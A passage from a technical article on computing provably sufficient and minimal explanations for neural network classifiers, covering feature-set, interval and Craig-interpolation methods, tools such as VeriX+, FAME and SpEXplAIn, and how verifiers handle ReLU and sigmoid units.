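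A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests on single features. To check a proposed explanation, a program searches the leaves with a different class for one that an input with the explanation's fixed values could still reach. Each check is fast, so deletion finds a minimal explanation in polynomial time. Finding a smallest explanation means choosing the fewest features that rule out all those leaves, which is a hitting-set problem. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that finding one is NP-hard even for trees with yes-or-no features.

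For ReLU networks, finding a minimal explanation takes at most m queries, each hard in the worst case. Finding a smallest explanation is harder. It involves deciding whether there is a set of at most k features such that every input agreeing with the sample on those features gets the sample's class. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, again for yes-or-no features. As far as anyone knows, even a solver that answered every query instantly would need exponentially many queries in the worst case.

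Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found a type of network for which sorting works after all. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results:

```
f(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fm(xm)
```

With two classes, the sign of f decides the prediction. The functions fi need not be linear, and the total loss is still the sum of the individual losses. If f is positive at the sample, the loss from freeing feature i is the value of fi at the sample minus its lowest value in the allowed range. The algorithm uses a verifier to compute lower and upper bounds on each loss, one small network at a time, and tightens them only until the intervals no longer overlap, which is enough to sort the features by loss. A binary search with about log m queries on the whole model then finds how many of the features with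 the smallest losses can be freed.

The resulting explanation is sufficient and smallest, provided the verifier is complete. On breast-cancer data, the explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, whereas deleting features in their plain order left 16.6 and took 635 seconds. On the FICO HELOC credit data, the new method was slower than deletion, taking 318 seconds rather than 146, but it found a smaller explanation, with 5.6 features rather than 15.6.

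Bassan and colleagues also replaced each proof with a test on 1,000 evenly spaced sample values. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but a verifier later confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on the other.

### From single values to ranges

An abductive explanation usually leaves some of the margin unused, and an interval explanation can use it to widen fixed values into ranges. At (1, 1, 3), the explanation x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 leaves x2 free, which uses 12 of the margin of 17 and leaves 5. Raising x1 or x3 only increases the margin for class 1, so both ranges can extend up to 4. Lowering x1 reduces the margin by 6 per unit, and lowering x3 reduces it by 5.

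If x1 goes first, it can fall by 5/6, and nothing remains for x3. If x3 goes first, it can fall by 1, and nothing remains for x1. The two results are

```
x1 first:   1/6 ≤ x1 ≤ 4   and   3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4     volume 15.3
x3 first:     1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4   and   2 ≤ x3 ≤ 4     volume 24
```

One box has over one and a half times the volume of the other, although neither contains the other and neither can grow in any direction. Kolárik and colleagues observe that features early in the order usually get wider ranges, and that the box typically doesn't have the largest possible volume. Requiring the largest volume would remove the dependence on order, but it would replace a series of yes-or-no queries with a much harder optimisation problem.

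For a network without such a simple rule, the program finds each end of a range by trial. It tries a wider range, runs the query, and moves halfway back if there is a counterexample. After any finite number of steps, the solver has proved the range it keeps, so the explanation is sufficient. But if the search stops early, the range is not guaranteed to be as wide as possible, because the true limit may lie slightly further out. For example, halving from 1 towards 0 never exactly reaches a bound of 1/6.

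### Avoiding exact queries

Most of the work on larger networks tries to make the queries faster or to avoid them. Gomes and colleagues first use interval arithmetic to compute the lowest and highest possible value of each sum in the network from the ranges of the features. For (1, 1, 3) with x1 free, the sum entering the first unit lies between 3 and 11. The sum entering the second lies between −6 and −2, so that unit outputs 0. Then o1 is at least 3 and o2 is at most −3, which shows without calling a solver that x1 can stay free.

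With x1 and x2 both free, interval arithmetic gives o1 a range of −1 to 11 and o2 a range of −11 to 1. The overlap doesn't answer the query, because interval arithmetic treats the values in a layer as if they varied independently and can make the ranges too wide. A mixed-integer solver then decides the query exactly. The ranges still simplify the solver's problem, since a unit whose state they determine no longer needs a switch variable.

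Because the exact solver makes the final check, the explanations are the same as those of plain deletion, both sufficient and minimal. For 180 images of digits and a network of 6 layers with 12 neurons each, the total time fell 89%, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. On small networks, the extra step took more time than it saved. With the smallest network for the Sonar dataset, the time rose from 6 to 13 seconds.

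Many tools for image classifiers also make the problem easier by restricting the guarantee to a neighbourhood of the sample, where a freed pixel can change only by a small amount ε. VeriX and VeriX+ both do this, but they process the pixels in different orders. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's output when only that pixel varies. It then tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. Its paper reports explanations 38% smaller on GTSRB traffic signs and a 90% reduction in time on MNIST.

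De Palma and colleagues compared the two orders on a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with the VeriX order and 357 with the VeriX+ order. Both orders give minimal explanations whenever the verifier settles every query, so minimal explanations can differ widely in length.

### When the verifier runs out of time

According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers have computed explanations with guaranteed minimality only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. On larger networks, the verifier times out, and pixels stay fixed because it gives no answer. In an extreme case, a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard method took about four hours per MNIST image with 60 seconds per query and fixed 452 pixels. It found no counterexamples, so it did not show that any of those pixels was needed.

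De Palma and colleagues changed what happens after a timeout. Their method labels the pixel "unknown" and lets it vary in all later queries, although nobody has proved that this is safe. This enlarges the search region, which makes counterexamples easier to find. If a later query still proves that the prediction holds, the proof also covers the case where the unknown pixels are fixed. The explanation consists of the unknown pixels and those with a counterexample, and is therefore sufficient. On the same images, it averaged 457 pixels, 207 of them with a counterexample, and took 74 minutes.

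The explanation is still not guaranteed to be minimal. A counterexample may depend on changes to the unknown pixels, but the explanation fixes those pixels, so it may not need the pixel being tested.

FaVeX also reuses work between queries, since each query usually frees only one more pixel than the last. It starts from the previous query's case splits, and it looks for a counterexample by taking the most promising input from the previous search and changing only the new pixel. On small networks, this made it up to 16 times faster than the block search, with practically identical explanations. Its average results on MNIST show how the cost grows:

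| Network | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 × 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Fully connected, 2 × 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The two convolutional rows give results for the method with unknown pixels, averaged over only ten and three images respectively. Their ReLU counts are for colour images slightly larger than MNIST's. Both networks had special training that makes them easier to verify, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder to explain.

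### Explaining an over-approximation

Another approach is to explain a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the network. Any set of features that forces the class in the simpler model also forces it in the network. However, a minimal set for the simpler model may not be minimal for the network, because a counterexample in the simpler model may be one that the network never produces. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons to build a much smaller network of this kind. When the method cannot prove on the small network that a set is sufficient, it gradually restores the network's size, which makes the proofs more precise and can leave more features out of the explanation.

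FAME replaces the network with linear bounds. For each rival class, it computes a linear function that is at least as high as the rival's lead over the predicted class throughout the neighbourhood. This function has a margin, and each feature has a loss, so the budget calculation applies again. FAME can free a batch of pixels at once if their losses add up to no more than the margin for every rival class.

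With more than two classes, finding the largest such batch is NP-hard because each rival class has its own budget. A greedy method that always adds the pixel using the smallest share of the tightest budget came within nine pixels of the largest batch on average. After each round, FAME recomputes the bounds for a smaller region, in which only a limited number of the remaining pixels can vary. This tightens the bounds, so more pixels can be freed.

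On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME's explanations averaged 322 features and took 7 seconds, compared with 338 features and 185 seconds for VeriX+. FAME's explanations can be smaller even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimality, because a minimal set need not be the smallest. On a fully connected network for the same images, FAME was again faster, but its explanations were larger, with 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+. FAME guarantees that its explanations are sufficient, and that they are minimal relative to the linear bounds. Running VeriX+ afterward makes the explanation truly minimal, but this raised the time on the convolutional network to 138 seconds.

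Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers, trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. With ε at 2/255, a single round of FAME freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The full pipeline adds a step that can only free more pixels, but the paper reports a lower average for it, 241, so the two averages presumably cover different images. By either average, the explanation fixes more than half of the pixels. It is sufficient, but nobody knows how far it is from minimal.

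### Ruling out one rival class

An explanation normally has to rule out every other class, including those that would be harmless mistakes. ViTaX, the tool presented in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user name the one class whose confusion with the prediction matters, such as a 60 km/h limit for a stop sign. It ranks the features by how strongly the output for the named class responds to them. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of features, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by ε without the named class overtaking the predicted one.

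ViTaX reports the features that can change, whereas VeriX reports those that must stay fixed, so the sizes of their explanations are hard to compare directly. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues report an average of 121 features in 12 seconds for ViTaX and 472 features in 700 seconds for VeriX. The ViTaX result therefore fixes the other 663 pixels, compared with 472 for VeriX. A shorter ViTaX list also gives a weaker guarantee, because fewer features can safely vary.

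The fixed features are sufficient only against the named rival and within the neighbourhood, and they need not be minimal. The search frees only an unbroken run of features from the top of one ranking, so it can stop at a sensitive feature even when many lower-ranked features could also be freed. Guaranteeing that this run is the longest safe one requires a complete solver. If the solver is sound but incomplete, the reported run is safe but may be too short.

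## How can a proof produce an explanation that relates features to one another?

Fixing a feature and giving it a range both constrain one feature at a time. The resulting explanation is a conjunction of constraints such as x1 ≥ 1 and x3 = 3, so the inputs that satisfy it form a box with sides parallel to the axes. Class boundaries are rarely parallel to the axes. In the example network, the boundary is the slanted plane 6·x1 + 5·x3 = 4·x2, and class 1 takes up 91% of the cube. The largest box that contains only class 1 inputs takes up 41% of the cube, and the largest such box that also contains the sample point (1, 1, 3) takes up just under 40%.

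A condition that relates features, such as 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4·x2, can follow the plane. Labbaf and colleagues take the explanation from the solver's proof that the sample point can't have another class, because the solver already does the relevant arithmetic in that proof. Trial and error is a poor way to find such a condition, since there are infinitely many ways to weight the features and each candidate would need its own query.

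### Craig interpolants

Suppose two formulas A and B contradict each other. A Craig interpolant, named after the logician William Craig, is a formula I with three properties:

- A implies I.
- I contradicts B.
- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

To explain a prediction, let A be the sample point, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3, and let B be the rest of the query: the network, the domain and "not class 1". A implies the formula I, so I covers the sample point. I contradicts B, so the network assigns class 1 to every allowed input that satisfies I, which makes I a space explanation. A contains only feature variables, so I cannot contain variables for hidden units or outputs.

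The solver has to prove only one query unsatisfiable, the one with every feature fixed. The deletion algorithm starts from the same unsatisfiable query but then has to solve a new one for each feature it tries to free.

Program verifiers have used interpolants since the early 2000s, mainly to find loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true however often a loop repeats. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, traces this use to an algorithm that Kenneth McMillan proposed in 2003. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, later adapted interpolants to neural networks by replacing "implies" with "makes probable". The input makes a condition on a hidden layer probable, and that condition makes the prediction probable. For handwritten sevens, bounds on about three of a layer's 4,732 units predicted the network's output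 with 98% precision.

McMillan then traced these conditions back to the image, which gave explanations that bound 12.4 of the 784 pixels on average. The explanations predicted the output correctly 99.6% of the time on held-out images, but about half of them held for none of the 40,000 images, so the precision of that half is unknown. McMillan calls these explanations statistical rather than causal, because an unusual image can satisfy the bounds and still get another class, which cannot happen with a logical interpolant.

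### Reading an inequality off a proof

A Farkas certificate refutes a set of inequalities by adding multiples of them until the variables cancel. Rümmer gives the standard way to turn a certificate into an interpolant, which is to add only the inequalities from A, with the same multipliers. The sum follows from A. It contradicts B, because adding the multiples from B completes the refutation. Any variable left in the sum must also occur in B, since the multiples from B have to cancel it.

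For the sample point (1, 1, 3), the solver can start by splitting on the state of the second unit. If that unit is inactive, the classifier predicts class 1 for every allowed input, so the proof of this case doesn't use the sample point's values and adds no condition to the explanation.

If the second unit is active, a2 = x2 − x1 − x3. A ReLU never returns less than its input, so a1 is at least 2·x1 + x3 whatever the state of the first unit. Since o2 > o1 means 4·a2 > a1, the two sides of the contradiction are

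```
from B:    6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 < 0

from A:    6 × ( x1 ≥ 1 )
           4 × ( −x2 ≥ −1 )
           5 × ( x3 ≥ 3 )
sum:       6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17
```

The interpolant is 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17. The 17 is the sample's margin, which also limited which features could be freed. Setting the left side equal to 17 gives a plane through the sample point, and the explanation covers that plane and everything on the side away from class 2.

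The same proof yields a more general explanation through a dual method, which Kolárik and colleagues describe in their survey. The method swaps A and B, computes the interpolant, and negates it. Here the interpolant is B's share of the sum, 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 < 0. Its negation, 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0, is this network's exact rule for class 1.

Any threshold between 0 and 17 would also give a correct explanation. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes the step geometrically, with A and B as polyhedra that don't meet and the interpolant as a plane that separates them. The proof fixes the tilt of the plane, and the choice of algorithm determines how close the plane lies to the sample.

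Most proofs have several cases, each with its own interpolant. When the cases come from B, as the states of the ReLUs do, the explanation joins their interpolants with "and", because it has to contradict B in every case. When they come from A, it joins them with "or". In the basic method, A is a single sample point and adds no cases, so the explanation is an "and" of inequalities and the region it covers is a polyhedron.

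### A different proof gives a different explanation

The solver could also have refuted the query with a shorter argument. At the sample point, the sum entering the second unit is −3, so that unit is inactive, and an inactive second unit rules out class 2. The contradiction is now between x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3, which follows from the sample point, and x1 − x2 + x3 < 0, which holds whenever the second unit is active. The table compares the explanations from the two proofs, with the share of the cube that each one covers:

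| What the proof uses | Plane through the sample | Share | Dual | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs | 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17 | 39% | 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0 | 91% |
| The state of the second unit | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 | 32% | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 | 83% |

Every input that satisfies x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 gets class 1, but this inequality is strictly narrower than the exact rule. It excludes (2, 4, 1), where the second unit is active and class 1 still scores higher, 1 to −1. The shorter proof does not cover such inputs, so changing the threshold in its inequality cannot produce the exact rule.

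The two planes through the sample tilt differently, so neither explanation contains the other. For example, (4, 4, 2) satisfies 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17 but not x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3, while (0, 0, 3) satisfies only the second inequality.

All four explanations are correct, and the solver's search order determines which proof it finds. When Labbaf and colleagues ran their own tool on this network and sample, one explanation resembled the sum entering the second unit, which is what the shorter proof would give. They criticise earlier methods for depending on the order in which they visit the features. Interpolation removes that dependence, but its explanations depend on the proof instead, which is harder for a user to see or control. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that interpolation algorithms are "blind" to the purpose of the formula and give little control over its shape.

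Interpolation can also start from an explanation found by another method. Suppose A is the abductive explanation x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, with x2 free. Since x2 does not occur in A, it cannot occur in the interpolant, and the solver has to use the upper limit of x2, which is 4, instead. The argument about the second unit then gives x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which covers half the cube. The dual of the argument about the outputs gives 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 16, which covers 73% of the cube. Each interpolant contains the abductive explanation by construction.

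### Five algorithms, from strongest to weakest

In logic, a formula is stronger than another if it implies the other, so a stronger explanation covers fewer inputs. Labbaf and colleagues built a tool, USI's *SpEXplAIn* (USI is the University of Lugano), that offers five interpolation algorithms for linear arithmetic. For the same proof, each explanation in this list implies the next:

| Option | What it returns for one contradiction | Result for the proof about the outputs |
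|---|---|---|
| stronger | an "and" of several inequalities | x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 |
| strong | the sum of A's inequalities | 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 17 |
| mid | the same sum with a lower threshold | a threshold between 0 and 17 |
| weak | the negated sum of B's inequalities | 6·x1 − 4·x2 + 5·x3 ≥ 0 |
| weaker | an "or" of inequalities, if B's sum splits | the same as "weak" |

The "stronger" option adds inequalities together only when necessary. *Efficient Generation of Craig Interpolants in Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2009) explains that the additions serve only to remove variables that occur in A alone. Keeping the inequalities separate gives a stronger formula, because they imply their sum but are not implied by it. A sample point has no variables of its own, so no inequalities need to be added, and the result is again a set of separate bounds on single features.

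In the example, those bounds still form a box with some volume. In a larger network, one case of the proof may use x1 ≥ 1 and another x1 ≤ 1, and joining them with "and" fixes x1 at 1 again. This is presumably why the option freed no features in the experiments. According to the manual from USI, the option often doesn't expand the input.

The manual lists a separate option for how to combine the cases of a proof. The default method tends to produce an "and", while its dual tends to produce an "or". The "or" covers more inputs but can be harder to simplify.

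### What the first experiments found

Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on neural networks for three datasets. The heart-attack model has 13 features, two classes and one hidden layer of 50 units. Some of its features are categories or counts, which the network treats as continuous numbers. They explained its predictions for 303 patients. The obesity model has 15 features, seven classes and three hidden layers with 40 units in total. The MNIST model has 784 pixels, ten classes and one hidden layer of 200 units.

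On the heart-attack model they compared interpolation, using the "weak" option, with feature sets and intervals. A feature counts as relaxed if the explanation no longer fixes it to a single value:

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Inequalities or equations | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature set | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

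Interpolation was the fastest method and left no feature fixed, but its formulas were five to six times as long. The real difference in length is larger, because an inequality from interpolation can involve all 13 features, while each term of an interval explanation involves only one.

The comparison has some limits. Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version of the interval method, because the published one was for decision trees, and they allowed it only a few attempts to widen each range. The share of relaxed features also doesn't measure how far each feature can move, so a feature that can vary by a thousandth counts the same as one that can take any value.

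The average length of 51 equals the 50 hidden units plus the one rival class. On MNIST, "strong", "mid" and "weak" all gave 209 terms, which equals the 200 hidden units plus the nine rival classes. This suggests that the proofs determine the state of every hidden unit and then compare the outputs, as the shorter proof for the example network does. If so, many of these explanations cover only inputs that leave most units in the same state as the sample, even where the class region extends further.

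The choice of algorithm had a large effect on the length of the formula and almost none on the time:

| Option | Heart attack: relaxed | Heart attack: terms | MNIST: terms | MNIST: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0% | 20.1 | 927 | 9.2 s |
| strong | 97% | 51.0 | 209 | 10.1 s |
| mid | 100% | 51.0 | 209 | 10.3 s |
| weak | 100% | 51.0 | 209 | 10.4 s |
| weaker | 100% | 198.2 | about 67,330 | 10.6 s |

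Even the 209-term formula can be very long when written out, because each inequality may include a weight for every pixel, or about 164,000 weights in total.

Labbaf and colleagues conclude that their explanations are more general than existing ones. The most direct test is inclusion, where one explanation covers every input that the other covers. A solver can check this with one implication. When they compared interpolation explanations with interval explanations this way, the two were consistently "not comparable", meaning that their regions overlapped but neither contained the other. Explanations from different interpolation algorithms were also often not comparable after a further step shortened the formulas.

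The claim of greater generality therefore rests mainly on the share of relaxed features and on two-dimensional pictures of the regions. The pictures are projections, which show a pair of values as covered if some values of the other 11 features make the explanation true, so they can make a region look much larger than it is. For example, the "weaker" explanations filled the whole picture without covering the whole domain. The evidence is stronger for interpolation that starts from an interval explanation, because inclusion checks confirmed that the result was strictly larger. This interpolation took 2.53 seconds and produced 63.5 terms on average.

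### Dropping inequalities that the proof does not need

The guarantee may not depend on every inequality in an explanation. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own. If some of the explanation's inequalities already contradict B, the solver can drop the others, which makes the explanation shorter and more general.

Cores can also produce the simpler explanations directly. A core of the three equations x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3 is a set of features that suffices for the prediction. If we first split each equation into two inequalities, a core can keep just one of the two. At (1, 1, 3), x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 are enough to contradict B, and they describe the box of volume 12 from the first comparison of explanations. Kolárik and colleagues note in their survey that such a core is a special case of an interpolant.

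Solvers can extract a core from a finished proof with little extra computation, but it may still contain unnecessary inequalities. To get an irreducible core, the solver tries to remove each remaining inequality in turn, just as the deletion algorithm tries to free each feature. Labbaf and colleagues measured both kinds of core on the heart-attack model. With the "strong" option, an ordinary core reduced the average number of inequalities from 51.0 to 44.6 and raised the time from 0.04 to 0.83 seconds. An irreducible core left only 3.8 inequalities but took 16.77 seconds, about 200 times as long as computing the feature sets.

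Even on a model with 50 hidden units, shortening the formula therefore loses the speed of a single query, so the single-query advantage over feature sets applies only to the long formulas. On the larger models, full reduction never finished within the two-hour limit for each dataset. On MNIST, even computing ordinary cores timed out for every option except "stronger", where the core removed nothing.

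### Focusing on chosen features

A doctor may want to know how age and cholesterol jointly affect one prediction when every other feature stays at the patient's value. Interpolation can answer this question if one moves the equations for the other features from A to B. The solver then generalises only age and cholesterol, whose equations remain in A, and the explanation consists of the interpolant and the moved equations.

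In the example network, suppose we ask about x1 and x3 with x2 fixed at 1. Then A is x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, and B now includes x2 = 1. The dual of the proof about the outputs gives 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 4 together with x2 = 1. This describes class 1 exactly on that slice of the cube but doesn't cover other values of x2. The earlier condition, 6·x1 + 5·x3 ≥ 16, restricts x1 and x3 much more because it has to guarantee class 1 for every value of x2.

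Labbaf and colleagues compared this method on the heart-attack model with taking the same slice through a general explanation. Before reduction, the two regions were identical. After full reduction, the focused explanations had 9.4 terms on average and took 2.5 seconds, while the general ones had 17.4 terms and took 7.9 seconds.

The focused regions also covered more of the slice. For age and cholesterol, the focused region strictly contained the other in 65% of cases, and the two were not comparable in the remaining 35%. For age and blood pressure, the figures were 84% and 16%. Inclusion works better as a test here because, with only two features, there are fewer directions in which one region can extend beyond the other.

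### Scaling with inputs and with layers

Labbaf and colleagues also compared how the running times of interpolation and VeriX grow. They resized MNIST images to sizes between 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 pixels and trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. VeriX's time rose steeply with the number of pixels, because it runs a query for each one, while interpolation's time stayed fairly stable. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, VeriX's time grew moderately and interpolation's grew much more.

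In principle, depth should not matter so much, because a sample point fixes every feature and a single pass through the network then determines the state of every unit. But an unguided solver may guess the states of units in later layers before it has determined those in earlier layers. In their September 2026 paper on neuron activations, Kolárik and colleagues use the states at the sample point in two ways.

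With the guidance described earlier, the solver first tries each ReLU unit's state at the sample point but can still reverse it. Fixing the states removes that choice. If a unit is active at the sample point, the formula sets its output equal to its input, and if it is inactive, the formula sets its output to 0. With every unit fixed, the network becomes linear and the solver has no ReLU cases left to split.

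### Why fixing units keeps the explanation sound

The restricted formula describes a different network, so an explanation of its predictions may be wrong about the original one. At (1, 1, 3), the first unit is active and the second is inactive. The restricted network therefore computes

```
o1 = 2·x1 + x3
o2 = −(2·x1 + x3)
```

Since x1 and x3 are never negative, this network assigns class 1 to every input in the domain, so even the empty condition "true" is a correct explanation. That condition is wrong for the original network, which assigns class 2 to (0, 4, 0).

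Kolárik and colleagues repair this by adding the conditions under which each fixed unit is in its fixed state. Here, these are 2·x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3. For any allowed input that satisfies both these conditions and the explanation of the restricted network, every fixed unit in the first layer is in its fixed state, so the original and restricted networks compute the same values there. The second layer then receives the same values in both networks, and the same argument applies to it and to each later layer. The outputs therefore agree, so the guarantee for the restricted network holds for the original one on all these inputs.

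The combined explanation no longer covers the input (0, 4, 0), which violates x2 ≤ x1 + x3. It still covers 83% of the cube, compared with 32% for x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3, which the "strong" option produces from the proof about the second unit. The planes of the added conditions lie where a unit changes state, whereas the plane from the "strong" option passes through the sample point. Fixing units can therefore give a more general explanation, even though it excludes every input that changes the state of a fixed unit.

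Fixing the states of units can also give a very narrow explanation. If the sum entering a unit is almost zero at the sample, the plane where the unit changes state passes close to the sample. Kolárik and colleagues suggest leaving such units unfixed.

They also test a hybrid method. It first looks for an adversarial example, an input close to the sample that gets a different class, by repeatedly moving the sample a small step in the direction that most weakens the prediction. It then fixes the units that have the same state for the sample and the adversarial example, and leaves the rest free so that the explanation can still extend past the state changes that occur on the way across the class boundary.

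### Results on deeper networks

Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with 50 units per layer, with up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to eight for medical data. They used 100 sample points per dataset and allowed between 5 and 15 minutes per explanation. The plain encoding failed beyond four hidden layers on the heart-attack data and performed similarly on the other datasets. Guidance, fixing and the hybrid all worked on much deeper networks.

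Fixing every unit was the fastest method on the medical data and on GTSRB traffic signs. On deep networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ran into timeouts, which Kolárik and colleagues attribute to the solver's simplex procedure. Fixing every unit leaves no ReLU cases to split, but the linear system can still take very long to solve. The hybrid avoided this problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

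They checked generality by inclusion on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, using the "strong" option:

- 98% of the explanations from the plain encoding and from guidance were equivalent.
- Fixing every unit gave an explanation that contained the guided one in every case.
- The hybrid's explanation contained the guided one in 95% of cases.

Fixing the units' states did not make these explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region in which no unit changes state is still large, and that interpolation generalises more easily when the constraints are simple. In many of the checks with the weaker options, however, neither explanation contained the other.

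Fixing units also helped a solver that doesn't use interpolation. In a smaller experiment, Kolárik and colleagues treated each layer as one step of a program and searched for an invariant, a condition on the units that holds after every layer and rules out the other classes. On the medical data, the search mostly timed out with the ordinary network and was much faster with fixed units. On images, it timed out with or without fixed units.

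The new methods were much faster than VeriX on all three image datasets. VeriX was slightly faster than all of them on the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features. With 200 units per layer, many runs timed out, including most of VeriX's runs on images. Fixing still scaled well on traffic signs.

This is weaker evidence against feature-based methods in general. Kolárik and colleagues could not get VeriX+, the faster successor to VeriX, to run on their test suite, and they left a comparison with the neuron-merging method of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues to future work. The group that built SpEXplAIn also ran its evaluations. According to USI, the tool currently accepts only fully connected ReLU networks, so the image results do not cover the convolutional networks on which other groups have tested feature-based explanations.

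The two kinds of explanation also differ in size. An explanation from VeriX is a list of pixels and their values, so it takes up only a few kilobytes. The formulas from interpolation grow with the network and the number of inputs, and the largest take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each.

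## Does the guarantee survive smooth activations and attention?

The networks explained so far consist of linear pieces, so a linear formula can describe them exactly. The same is true of networks with max pooling, which returns the largest of several values. Many other networks contain curves. Some use the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a similar curve from −1 to 1. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain attention, layer normalisation and often GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. A linear formula can only describe regions with flat faces, so it can't describe any of these exactly. They differ in how much more the language would need:

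| Component | Language that expresses it exactly |
|---|---|
| ReLU, max pooling | linear real arithmetic |
| Layer normalisation, products inside attention | real arithmetic with multiplication |
| Sigmoid, tanh, softmax | real arithmetic with multiplication and e^x |
| GELU | the same, plus the normal distribution function |

The encoding can leave out a sigmoid at the end of a two-class network, as it does a final softmax, because the sigmoid returns at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0. Smooth functions inside the network must be handled differently.

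### Enclosing a curve between two lines

Most verifiers replace a curve with an over-approximation made of straight lines. On the interval from 0 to 2, the sigmoid bends downwards. The chord that joins its end points, 0.5 + 0.190·x, runs below the curve, and the tangent at x = 1, 0.731 + 0.197·(x − 1), runs above it. The formula drops the equation a = σ(x) and only requires a to lie between the lines:

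```
0.5 + 0.190·x  ≤  a  ≤  0.732 + 0.197·(x − 1)
```

The upper line starts from 0.732 because σ(1) is 0.73106. With 0.731, the line would fall just below the curve at x = 1 and exclude a value that the network produces. Rounding must move the lines away from the curve.

Before rounding, the lines are at most 0.047 apart. If the solver splits the interval at x = 1 and draws a new chord and tangent for each half, the largest gap falls to 0.012. Each further halving cuts the gap to about a quarter but adds cases. Fifty sigmoid units with four segments each have 4^50 combinations, compared with 2^50 for fifty ReLUs.

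Intervals that contain 0 need more care because the sigmoid curves upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. Between −2 and 2, for example, the chord crosses the curve, so the verifier has to adjust the slopes of its bounding lines until neither crosses the curve.

### Sufficient, but perhaps too long

A classifier with two features between 0 and 2 and a single sigmoid shows what the lines do to an explanation:

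```
o1 = x2 + 0.15·x1
o2 = σ(x1)
```

The classifier predicts class 1 if o1 ≥ o2. At the sample point (1, 0.6), the outputs are 0.75 and 0.731, so the prediction is class 1. If x2 stays at 0.6, the prediction is class 1 for every allowed x1, because σ(x1) − 0.15·x1 never exceeds 0.593. Therefore x2 = 0.6 is a minimal explanation on its own.

The solver can't prove this with the two lines in place of the curve, because the upper line only keeps σ(x1) − 0.15·x1 below about 0.629, which is more than 0.6. The solver may return x1 = 1.8 with a = 0.88 as a counterexample, since o1 is only 0.87 there. But σ(1.8) is 0.858, so the real network predicts class 1 at that input and the counterexample is spurious. The deletion algorithm still keeps x1 and ends with both features fixed, which is a correct explanation with one more feature than it needs.

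As with the merged networks described earlier, an "unsatisfiable" answer also holds for the real network, but a "satisfiable" one may not. A program can run the network on the returned input, and if the class has not changed, the solver can split the interval and try again. In the example, one split at x1 = 1 is enough. The tangents on the two halves keep σ(x1) − 0.15·x1 below 0.59 and 0.594, so the query becomes unsatisfiable and x1 is free.

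Without such a check, an explanation is minimal only for the over-approximation. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations, which are correct only if changing their features can change the class. The spurious counterexample would make {x1} a contrastive explanation, although changing x1 alone cannot change the class.

The lines can even be too loose to prove the class of the sample point itself. For the sample (1.8, 0.6), the lines drawn for the whole interval still allow a = 0.88 with both features fixed, so the first query fails. Lines for the single value x1 = 1.8 would close the gap, but a tool that computes its lines once and reuses them has no proven explanation from which to start removing features. Boumazouza and colleagues describe this case for FAME, which can't free any feature when its bounds are too loose. This is one reason FAME recomputes its bounds for smaller regions.

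Explanations from interpolation stay correct too. An interpolant that contradicts the over-approximation also contradicts the network, which is a special case of it. Kolárik and colleagues say that their framework covers smooth activations in this way, though they define their networks with ReLU. For the small classifier, the dual method gives

```
x2 ≥ 0.535 + 0.047·x1
```

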